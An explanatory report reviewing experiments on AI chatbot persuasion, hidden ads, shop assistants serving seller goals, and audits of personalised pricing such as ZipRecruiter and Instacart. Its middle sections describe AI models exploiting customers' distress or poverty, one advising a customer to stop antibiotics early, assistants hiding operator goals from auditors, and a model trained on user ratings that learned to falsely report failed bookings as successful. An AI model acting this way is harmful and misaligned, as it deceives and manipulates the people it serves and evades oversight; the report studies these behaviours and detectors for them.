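The supplement task is the closest to shopping. Participants could trade some or all of a small bonus for a few days' supply. The chatbot could change which supplement people said they preferred, but it got no more of them to buy one than the cards did. In the investment task, it did change what people did with money, but the sum was about a dollar.

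Both groups received biased material, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to a slanted leaflet. It counts all changes of mind, including those that fair arguments produced, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy and treat manipulation as a separate question about the model's tactics. In the policy task, 30% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the prompt asked for such tactics and 9% when it did not, yet the two versions changed minds at similar rates.

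Results for participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so mostly Western findings may not apply everywhere.

### Ads inside a chatbot's answer

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot, and some of them received replies with personalised product ads embedded in the text. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated replies with unlabelled ads more highly than ordinary ones. They called the practice manipulative and intrusive only after learning about the ads.

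This is close to the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues regard as manipulation, since people valued the advice partly because they did not know a seller had shaped it. But people who like a reply will not necessarily buy the product in it, and a study of 179 people has too few participants to detect a small effect on purchases. The chatbot also put advertising in the answer itself, which OpenAI says ChatGPT does not do.

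### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All these experiments ensured that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when such a conversation has to arise by itself. They built a working assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. Those who already used another assistant could import a document of their preferences.

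For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version of the assistant that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or household budgets. The others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

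| Treatment | Change in standard deviations | Change on a five-point scale | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. The covert effect was about a tenth of the open one, and its confidence interval ran from zero to 0.069.

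Part of the reason was that the assistant had few opportunities to discuss basic income. It brought up the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When it did come up, the relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Limited exposure was not the whole reason, though, because adjusting for people who never received the arguments raised the estimate only to 0.068.

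People who used the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.13 points on five-point scales. A company that pushed harder might have persuaded more people but also lost more users.

This is the best evidence so far that survey experiments overstate what a covert assistant can do to political opinions. It is weaker evidence about shopping, because few people ask a chatbot about basic income, while someone looking for a baby thermometer brings up the subject herself. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to shopping because the participants were already discussing the subject on which the assistant was slanted. They were paid to talk about social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a rosy account and the others a balanced one. The rosy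 account shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### From short tasks to real purchases

Most of these experiments removed the defences that shoppers normally have. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window during the policy task to keep them from discovering that its charities were invented. The study's funds and supplements were also fictitious. Participants could not read reviews, compare prices elsewhere, ask a friend or return the product. They also decided about things they had no prior need for, with a small bonus or nothing at stake, and answered within minutes of the conversation. Sabour and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary because the scenarios were hypothetical and the stakes low.

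The effect may also weaken over time. Velez and colleagues estimated a covert effect of 0.099 standard deviations among participants who had an opening for a basic-income conversation in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the drop only suggests that the effect of a brief argument fades. Fading would protect someone who takes several months to choose a pension more than someone who can buy with one tap.

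Laboratory experiments could also miss harm for other reasons. A shop can repeat its message for years, choose when to send it and learn from each response, whereas a participant talks to the chatbot once. Researchers also have good reasons not to experiment on people in trouble. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make the study distressing, so their results are weak evidence of how a person in crisis would respond to the same chatbot.

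The 2017 beauty campaign is the main source here on purchases people made with their own money, and the reliability of its estimate depends on the unresolved dispute about Facebook's software. It also measured sales but not whether buyers were pleased with what they bought. A woman who saw an ad that suited her and liked the lipstick was not harmed, so even a reliable estimate would show only that the ads influenced purchases, not that they harmed buyers.

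Jiang and colleagues found that most of the assistants they tested would use a customer's distress or lack of money to push a seller's option, but they examined only the assistants' replies, not what customers did next.

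## Tests of AI assistants that serve a seller's goal

Up to four parties have a stake in a conversation with a shop's AI assistant. The developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the language model. The operator is the business that deploys the model and writes its system prompt, a set of instructions that can give the assistant a sales target in a single sentence. The customer sees only the assistant's replies. An auditor, such as a consumer-protection agency reading complaints, sees the conversation but not the system prompt.

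In the experiments of Sabour and Greubel, assistants with hidden goals of this kind moved real people towards worse choices. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants target customers who reveal a weakness, and whether an auditor could detect this.

### A refund or a voucher

In one test case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight can take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now", using the customer's best reason for taking the refund as an argument for an option worth $270 less.

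The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions like this one, each with two options, in 12 fields including travel, health and housing. Before introducing the operator's goal, they asked each model 20 times what it would advise. They kept a case only if at least 12 answers clearly chose an option and at least 80% of those chose the same one, which removed about 4% of cases. The operator's goal was then to promote the option the model had not recommended. Because the model had not leaned towards that option, the researchers could attribute a rise in replies favouring it to the operator's instruction.

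Each customer's message also contained one sentence about the customer's situation. In half of the messages, this sentence disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now". In the matched controls, it stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Two other language models then labelled whether each reply pushed the operator's option, and whether any sentence used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take it. Expressing sympathy alone did not count as using the customer's situation.

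An assistant can use a control customer's situation too, for instance by suggesting an upgrade because money is no problem. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured targeting as a difference between two differences:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Here $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to persuade them. In an invented example, a sales goal raises this share from 3% to 23% among customers who are short of money and from 2% to 12% among those who are not. The rises are 20 and 10 percentage points, so their difference, $\tau$, is 10 points.

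### What 15 models did

The researchers collected 619,600 replies from nine open models, which anyone can download, and six models from OpenAI and Google. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do it. Among the open models, the share of replies pushing the operator's option rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% when the system prompt only stated one. It reached 69.3% when the prompt offered the assistant 100 points for each success and told it to consider what the customer wanted and feared.

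The table gives the targeting effect $\tau$ for the nine open models together, in percentage points.

| What the customer disclosed | Goal stated plainly | Goal the assistant must hide | Points for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Money is tight | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The negative figures for knowledge mean that the goal led assistants to exploit customers' expertise more often than their ignorance. Whether a customer was alone made little difference to how often assistants used the customer's situation, but it did change the pitch. With customers who had nobody to ask, the assistants' most common tactic was to present the company's assistant as someone the customer could rely on.

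The effect also depended on the operator's goal. When the operator wanted to sell something more expensive or faster, customers' distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points and money trouble raised it by 5.7. When the operator wanted customers to skip a protection, such as an inspection or a second opinion, money trouble raised it by 12.7 points and distress by only 1.7. The assistants told anxious customers that paying would bring relief, and told poor customers that going without would save money. In one reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four, calling the remaining pills "mostly just an expensive precaution".

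The commercial models differed widely. Google's three Gemini models pushed a plainly stated goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, and the newest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal in 31.3% of replies, but it was less exploitative towards customers with money trouble than in the control condition. Told to sell a $120 seat selection, it advised a customer with little money not to buy it. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in 2.1% of replies or fewer under every instruction. Developers can evidently build models that rarely push a seller's goal, but an operator who wants a pushier assistant can choose another model.

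Because every customer was scripted, these figures show what models do when an operator asks, not how often shoppers encounter this behaviour. That frequency depends on how many operators write such instructions, which the experiment could not measure. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites with chatbot plug-ins from outside suppliers, but a plug-in need not have a hidden goal. The experiment also left out goals that agree with the model's own advice, which must be common, since a shop's own product is sometimes the right one. Each test consisted of one message and one reply in English, whereas a real customer can ask a follow-up question.

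The labels add some uncertainty, especially about whether a reply exploited the customer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two judging models scored 0.60 on exploitation and 0.85 on whether a reply pushed the goal. Two people who labelled 300 replies scored 0.69 and 0.90. When the two people agreed with each other and the two models did too, the people's label matched the models' 96% of the time, so the labels are less certain for borderline replies than for obvious ones.

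### Catching it from the conversation

An auditor cannot read the system prompt, so Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to judge from the conversation alone. They trained these detectors only on replies from the open models given a plainly stated goal. The tests also included other instructions and the OpenAI and Google models, which were not in the training data.

The best detectors distinguished exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. Guessing would have scored 50%. General-purpose models without special training scored at most 62% on the same task. The researchers trained and tested the detectors only on replies that both judges had labelled the same way, which probably left out some of the hardest cases.

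A detector needs the customer's message because the same reply can exploit one person and be harmless to another. The researchers found 4,226 replies whose label changed when they swapped the customer's disclosure for its opposite. On these replies, a detector without the message could only guess, while a detector with the message was right 96% of the time.

The detectors were weaker in the conversations where protection matters most. Among the open models, the best detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes when the customer was short of money and 10.4% when the customer was not. This may be because comforting and manipulative sentences share most of their words. Detectors also did worse on customer weaknesses that were missing from their training. The score on the one-from-each-group test described earlier, where guessing scores 50%, fell from 84% to 73%.

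It was even harder to tell whether an operator had ordered the push. Models sometimes push an option without being given a goal, so one bad reply doesn't prove that the business asked for it. When the system prompt told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, detectors scored 61% on open models and 53% on commercial ones. Two human annotators identified the source in 56% and 66% of a small sample of such replies. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised their score on commercial models from 53% to 84%, but they still did worse on a style that was not in their training. Hiding the goal has a drawback for the operator, since it cut pushing by the open models from 54.1% of replies to 26.2%.

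False alarms would limit large-scale use of these detectors. In a mixture where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, one of the better detectors caught 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in six would be correct. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look up the source of a push instead of inferring it.

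Customers can counter some sponsored advice with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated a study by Wu and others in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the new tests, a user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the bias towards sponsored options in all 12 models, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The prompt only helps customers who already suspect that the advice is sponsored.

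### Goals that come from training

An assistant can learn to exploit people even if no operator tells it to. Companies want users to like their assistants, and thumbs-up ratings give them free training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and the researchers used their ratings to sort its replies into good and bad examples. They trained it towards the good ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

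In one setting, users tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users who heard about the error tended to give poor ratings, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue, and the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use background details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, and encouraged the habit only in the 2%. Harmful encouragement scores well when only those users receive it, but would score badly if everyone did. The model targeted them even when the details did not describe them as gullible.

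A model has less opportunity to exploit the vulnerabilities of paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person rating it. An assistant with a memory of past chats has far more information about its user. Strümke and colleagues warned that software could find and exploit a vulnerability that nobody was looking for, and Williams and colleagues produced a working example.

The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking test the trained model stopped lying and instead talked people out of booking, which is harder to notice. The model trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

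The users in this experiment were language models that the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour, so it does not measure how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues answer that a tiny minority of such users is enough to produce the effect. They seem right about the mechanism, though a company that trains on many signals besides ratings might not get the same result. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial assistant today.

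*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models, with no operator, for chatbot versions of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own intentions. It used 660 prompts designed to provoke six such behaviours, and three language models judged the replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour that the prompt was designed to provoke.

The average doesn't measure commercial manipulation well, because the six behaviours include writing harmful content on request. Two of the others are more relevant to selling. Models tried to build a friendship with the user in 77% of the relevant replies, and favoured their developer's products in 29%, with rates for the latter ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. Kran and colleagues conclude that developers explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, but replies alone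 can't establish what a developer intended. One of the three judges, a Gemini model, was also more lenient than the other two when judging whether Gemini models favoured their developer's products.

All 14 models are now old, and the prompts were deliberately provocative, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current assistants behave in ordinary chats. The researchers also could not test the private system prompts that companies add to their chatbots, where an operator's goal would appear.

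### What the companies say about ads and memory

A shop's assistant gives the advice, while ads in a general chatbot appear next to the advice, at least for now. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses past chats and saved memories to choose ads only if a user has personalised ads switched on. If a user switches this off, the current conversation and hints from advertisers still determine which ads they see. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views.

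OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, also rule out ads in conversations that show serious financial hardship, grief, loneliness, unstable housing or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Enforcing this protection requires software that detects vulnerability, and the same kind of prediction could be used to exploit people. Under the policy, a passing reference does not necessarily exclude a conversation. Each customer in the tests by Jiang and colleagues revealed a weakness in a single sentence, which might well count as a passing reference.

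OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement and gambling, but may approve US ads for personal loans case by case. Leon, the warehouse worker who was $300 short, should see no loan ad while he discusses his rent crisis. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether that conversation could influence an ad he sees the next day while planning a holiday. If he messages an advertiser through an ad, the business sees what he writes, and an assistant answering for the business is in the position Jiang and colleagues tested.

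Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI to help select the posts and ads people see on its platforms in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for ads, but its examples of excluded topics do not include debt or loneliness. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can adjust their ad preferences but cannot opt out of the practice. Naidu (2025) notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the revised privacy policy also allows personalised ads inside Meta's AI products.

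Google's rules on using AI conversations for advertising depend on the product. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that the company does not use chats in the Gemini app to show ads, and that it will tell users clearly if this changes. This may change soon, because *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 7 December 2026) reports that Google plans to use those chats to identify when people want to buy something. In AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, the company already uses both the search and the generated answer to place ads, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

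Google's Personal Intelligence feature also lets its AI draw on a user's Gmail, calendar and photos. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says that if people connect their photos to Search through this feature, Search may use some of that data to personalise ads. By contrast, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its assistant, Claude, will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

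These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have little means of checking them. Bogen reports in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that, in tests, assistants sometimes told her team they had deleted a memory but revealed when pressed that they still had it. One reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could not. Bogen also argues that companies without ads have reasons to collect personal details, because an assistant that knows its user well is harder to leave.

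## Pricing experiments inside firms and price comparisons by outsiders

Outsiders find it hard to check how a company sets its prices, because a shopper usually knows only the price she was charged, while the seller knows them all. Some researchers work with a firm, or with detailed records of its customers, to estimate how much personalised prices would earn and who would pay more. Others audit prices from outside by sending many shoppers to the same shop at the same moment and comparing the prices they are offered.

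### A job site that tried out its prices

In 2015 the job site ZipRecruiter charged small employers $99 a month for a stream of matching CVs. The economists Dubé and Misra ran two pricing experiments there with the company's cooperation. Before new employers saw a price, they filled in a form about their business and the job, including the state, the type of work and whether the job came with medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no features. Their data therefore came from what buyers chose to report, not from cookies or browsing records.

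In the first experiment, ZipRecruiter showed 7,867 new employers one of ten prices between $19 and $399, picked at random. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 cost it only about a quarter of its subscribers. Dubé and Misra then fitted a version of the purchase formula from Mara's pharmacy in which the effect of the price also depends on the buyer:

$$P(\text{buy at price } p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a(x) + b(x)\,p)}}$$

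Here $x$ is an employer's answers, $a$ is how much such an employer wants the service, and $b$, which is normally negative, is how strongly a higher price puts it off. An extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the most profitable price for each employer is the one that maximizes $p \times P$. In a made-up example with $a = 0$, that price is about \$256 when $b = -0.005$ and about \$511 when the employer is half as sensitive to price.

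The best single price for all employers was $327. The best personalised prices ran from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. ZipRecruiter's managers would not go above $499, so the second experiment capped prices there. It covered about 5,300 small employers over three weeks in the autumn of 2015.

| Price shown | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
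| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalised, from $99 to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Personalised prices brought in 84% more than the old price and 10% more than a flat $249. The 10% gain is less certain, since a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the two schemes were equally profitable.

The experiment could not measure the effect on buyers as directly, because an employer that subscribes at $249 doesn't reveal whether it would have paid $300 or $900, so Dubé and Misra estimated consumer surplus from their model. Compared with charging every employer $327, uncapped personalised prices raised expected revenue by 19% and cut consumer surplus by 25%, but 63% of employers would have paid less under personalised pricing. These were typically smaller businesses, with about 10 employees, compared with 20 for those that would have paid more.

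The size of the loss depends heavily on which price the personalised prices replace. With the $499 cap, buyers lost 2% of their surplus compared with a flat $327, but 11% compared with the flat $249 that ZipRecruiter tested. Every personalised price in the model was above the old $99, so even the 63% who gained against $327 would have been worse off than before the experiments. An earlier version of the paper by Dubé and Misra estimated that consumers lost 47% of their surplus compared with the old price and 23% compared with the best single price. By those estimates, about two-thirds of the loss came from raising the price for everyone and one-third from personalising it.

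Only the general price rise lasted. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249, and it was still charging that in 2021.

Dubé and Misra also simulated rules that would stop the company from using some of the employers' answers. Buyers got less surplus under every rule than under the best single price, and under some rules they got less than under full personalisation. The four-buyer example showed how this can happen, because a poor grouping left those buyers with no surplus.

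### Cab rides in Prague and DVDs by post

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied prices that depend on what a company learns from repeated use. Liftago, a taxi app in Prague, asks nearby drivers to bid for each trip, and the passenger chooses among the offers. Cheaper offers often mean a longer wait. The economists used 1.9 million requests to estimate how much each passenger would pay to wait less. The average was about $14 an hour, but it was about $5 for patient, price-sensitive passengers and about $23 for impatient passengers who cared less about price. Differences between people mattered more than the time of day or the place.

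Buchholz and colleagues then used evening trips on one popular route to simulate what would happen if Liftago set the fares itself. They compared fares based on each passenger's past choices with fares set without using those choices. Personalising raised the platform's profit by 8% and the drivers' by 13%. It lowered total consumer surplus by about 2%, although most passengers (62.5%) gained. Surplus nearly tripled for passengers in the most sensitive quarter for both price and waiting, and fell by half for those in the least sensitive quarter for both.

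As at ZipRecruiter, most of the harm to buyers occurred without personalised pricing. Liftago takes a 10% fee and lets drivers compete. Replacing this system with fares set by the platform cut consumer surplus by a third, even when fares did not depend on who the passenger was.

The simulation also tested a menu that offers everyone the same choice between a quick, more expensive car and a slow, cheaper one, as Uber and Lyft already do. The menu raised the platform's profit by 0.7%, almost as much as knowing each passenger's impatience did (0.8%), and left passengers 1.7% better off. Most of the 8% gain came from also knowing how sensitive each passenger was to price, and the menu could not reproduce that part.

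Browsing history may be a good predictor of price sensitivity. Shiller (2020) estimated that a company setting prices from people's web-browsing histories could raise its profit by 12.99%, against 0.25% if it knew only demographics such as age and income. An earlier version, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), describes the method. Shiller used 2006 data on how often a panel of 61,312 computer users visited each of 4,788 websites to predict who subscribed to Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post. Visitors to film sites, Amazon and Wikipedia were more likely to subscribe, so his model would charge them more.

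The 2016 version reported slightly higher profit figures (14.55% and 0.30%) and an estimated 1.8% fall in consumer surplus. At least three-quarters of people would have paid a little less, and the median price would have fallen by 4%. The most eager 1% would have paid at least 17% more, and the highest price would have been nearly double the lowest.

Netflix took no part in the study, and its prices did not change during the year, so the data do not show how anyone responded to a different price. Shiller instead assumed that Netflix had already set its prices to maximise profit. This kind of assumption can be wrong, as ZipRecruiter was charging less than a third of its profit-maximising price. Shiller did check one such error, and found that the percentage gain stayed about the same if Netflix's profit-maximising prices were twice as high.

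| Company | Change in profit | Change in consumer surplus | Share of customers who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZipRecruiter (against the best single price) | +19% | −25% | 63% |
| Liftago (against fares that ignore the passenger) | +8% for the platform | −2% | 62.5% |
| Netflix (against its usual pricing, 2016 version) | +15% | −2% | At least 75% |

In all three cases, most customers gain a little and a minority lose more than the others gain. All the figures in the table are predictions. Only ZipRecruiter charged real customers personalised prices, and only for three weeks. The predictions also leave out the possibility that rival sellers will personalise their own prices in response. In some of the economic models, that response turns a loss for buyers into a gain.

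### Nine shoppers with invented histories

ZipRecruiter agreed to let economists name it, but a company with something to hide probably would not, so outside audits matter. In an early audit, Aniko Hannak and others (2014) compared the prices that shopping sites showed when visited with real people's cookies. Shiller credits them with some evidence of personalised prices, though they did not study how much sellers earned from those prices. Real cookies make the test realistic, but the auditor cannot know what the seller infers from them. Karan, Balepur and Sundaram call this the problem of consensus in *Your Browsing History May Cost You*. If the auditor thinks a shopper looks wealthy and the seller does not, the auditor learns little about how the seller treats wealthy people.

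The three researchers, at the University of Illinois, made the more modest assumption that sellers could tell when two shoppers had visited different websites. They built nine automated shoppers. Eight visited lists of sites that earlier researchers had associated with men, women, younger people or older people, and the ninth had no browsing history. All nine then searched the travel site Kayak for the same trip at the same time. Karan and colleagues compared prices only for identical tickets or rooms from the same seller. They repeated this for 58 days of flight searches and 116 days of hotel searches.

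Prices differed in only about 4.5% of the 4.2 million flight comparisons and 1.8% of the 11.1 million hotel comparisons. Of the 34 flight sellers, 25 varied their prices, as did 134 of the 427 hotel sellers, and a few did so heavily. At one flight seller, a shopper with a history from the "older people" lists had about a 96% chance of seeing a higher price than the shopper with no history. That shopper's expected loss was about $6, or roughly 2% of an average fare of $270.

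The shopper with no history usually got the best flight prices but sometimes got poor hotel prices. At one seller, it had nearly a 60% chance of a worse hotel price than the best-treated shopper. Private browsing, a defence the FTC mentions, can therefore raise a price as well as lower it.

The nine automated shoppers searched for the same item at the same time, which rules out changes in demand or cost as explanations for price differences. Each also started a new browsing session every day, so a random price test should have affected all nine about equally over several weeks. But the audit used only one shopper for each browsing history, so any other difference between shoppers that lasted the whole period would look like an effect of browsing.

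The audit does not show that older people pay more for flights. A second shopper, whose browsing history used a different list of sites meant to represent older people, had only a 39–49% chance of a higher price at the same seller. Karan and colleagues note that none of their histories came from a real older person, and they decline to say what the sellers inferred.

### The same groceries at five prices

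Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports the best-known audit, which the US think tank ran with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union. They audited the platform Instacart, which takes orders for supermarkets across the United States and in 2022 bought Eversight, a maker of price-testing software.

In September 2025 the investigators ran five tests at three Safeway and two Target stores. In four of them, researchers guided volunteers on a video call as they opened Instacart, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. In the fifth, participants did the same in a conference room in Washington. They all sent in screenshots and did not have to buy anything. To keep delivery from affecting the comparison, they chose pickup or gave the store's address for delivery.

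437 people took part, but the researchers could use only 193 submissions. Many of the others were missing screenshots or showed the wrong packet size or store. Excluding them could distort the estimated share of people who saw each price, but could not create price differences where none existed.

Of the items tested, 74% had more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7% on average. In Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total, $114.34, while others saw $119.85 or $123.93.

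Groundwork Collaborative applied the 7% to Instacart's estimate that a household of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries, which gave a possible cost of about $1,200 a year. A household would pay that much more only if it always saw the highest prices and was compared with one that always saw the lowest. If Instacart moves shoppers between groups from one test to the next, most households would pay more on some trips and less on others.

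### Who saw the higher prices

The investigators checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted a shopper's prices. They compared group averages, then used regressions, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The differences were small and could have been due to chance.

This is good evidence against large differences by income or race, but it cannot exclude small ones. If totals for a $100 basket typically vary by about $2.50 around their average, splitting 193 people into two equal groups could produce averages about 70 cents apart by chance, so an extra charge of 50 cents for one group would probably go unnoticed. The investigators also had no record of volunteers' browsing or purchases elsewhere, and they did not collect Instacart shopping histories in the Safeway tests, so they could have missed prices based on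 what someone usually buys.

The pattern of prices still fits random testing better than personalised pricing. Shoppers fell into a few groups (seven at the Target in Saint Paul), and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Some volunteers whose overall basket was cheap saw the highest price for particular products, such as peanut butter. This fits Instacart's account. The company told the investigators that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. Pricing based on estimated willingness to pay could also sort people into groups, but prices would then probably have varied with income or past use.

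Instacart's website advertised offers targeted at customers according to whether they were new, how close they were to a competing store and how they shopped offline. In 2022 the company had also listed household income and purchase history among the factors it could use in experiments. It told the investigators that brands using its advertising product "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts. This evidence suggests that Instacart could have personalised shelf prices, but nobody has shown that it did.

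### The dispute over random price tests

In *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* (2025), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that the audit presented an ordinary finding as sinister. He lists four reasons why two people might see different prices: a random experiment to learn about demand, deliberate randomising so that rivals can't predict prices, dynamic pricing, and price discrimination based on what each buyer will pay. He puts Instacart in the first category and says that critics treated it as the fourth.

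Albrecht is right that the audit does not show personalised pricing. Instacart's tests are price discrimination if the term covers any price difference that cost does not explain, but not under his definition, which requires the seller to base prices on people's willingness to pay.

He also argues that banning the tests would not help shoppers. By the standard measure of consumer surplus, buyers do better when prices vary at random around an average than when they stay at that average, because buyers can buy more when prices are low and less when they are high. Suppose a household buys $8 - p$ dozen eggs a month at a price of $p$ dollars. Its surplus is $(8-p)^2/2$, which is $8.00 at a steady price of $4. If the price is $3 in half the months and $5 in the other half, the surplus averages $8.50.

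The argument depends on the household being able to adjust. A household that needs four dozen eggs whatever they cost pays $12 in some months and $20 in others, so it gains nothing on average and has a less predictable bill. Groundwork Collaborative's main complaint is likewise that people cannot budget or compare shops when they can't tell what the price is. Instacart's website said that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". Albrecht accepts that someone might value stable prices for their own sake, but he regards that as separate from the standard argument.

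A larger weakness is the assumption that the average price stays the same. Companies run price tests to find a more profitable price, and Instacart advertised Eversight as a way to raise stores' sales by 1–3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2–5%. Those gains could come from lowering some prices, but they can also come from raising them. In ZipRecruiter's random test, for example, the ten prices averaged $160, and the company then charged everyone $249.

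Random tests can also lead to personalised prices. ZipRecruiter moved from random to personalised prices in about two months, using the responses to the random prices to work out what each kind of employer would pay. The audit does not show that Instacart personalised prices. Its chief executive said on a 2024 earnings call that the software helped to identify the product categories in which customers were more sensitive to price. That describes customers as a whole, but a company could combine the same test results with purchase histories to estimate each customer's sensitivity.

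### What Instacart stopped

The investigators published their results on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was immediately ending the price tests, which it said had "missed the mark for some customers", according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had earlier said that only ten retail partners used the tests.

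The tests at Target had a different origin. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. It said those tests had already ended.

Instacart still lets shops and food brands test promotions and discounts on its customers. Giving one shopper $1 off a $5 box of cereal and another nothing has the same effect on their bills as charging them $4 and $5. Shoppers may mind the discount less, since nobody pays more than the advertised price. The audit also found that shoppers who paid the same price were shown different discounts. Everyone at one Washington Safeway paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others, which could make $4.99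 look like a better bargain to some shoppers.

### Why personalised prices are hard to prove

An auditor who finds two prices for the same item has to rule out every explanation other than personal data, and random price tests are the hardest to exclude. Suppose Mara's account, full of baby products, shows a thermometer at $36, and an empty account shows it at $30. The shop might have based the difference on her history, or it might have assigned each account a price at random.

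The remedy is to give several accounts the same history. Suppose two accounts have Mara's history and two are empty. If one account in each pair sees $36 and the other sees $30, the history does not explain the difference. If both of Mara's accounts see $36 and both empty ones see $30, it might. But if the shop set each account's price by coin toss, that result would still occur one time in 16, and an auditor who checked 100 products this way would expect about six false alarms. A convincing test therefore needs more accounts or repeated visits.

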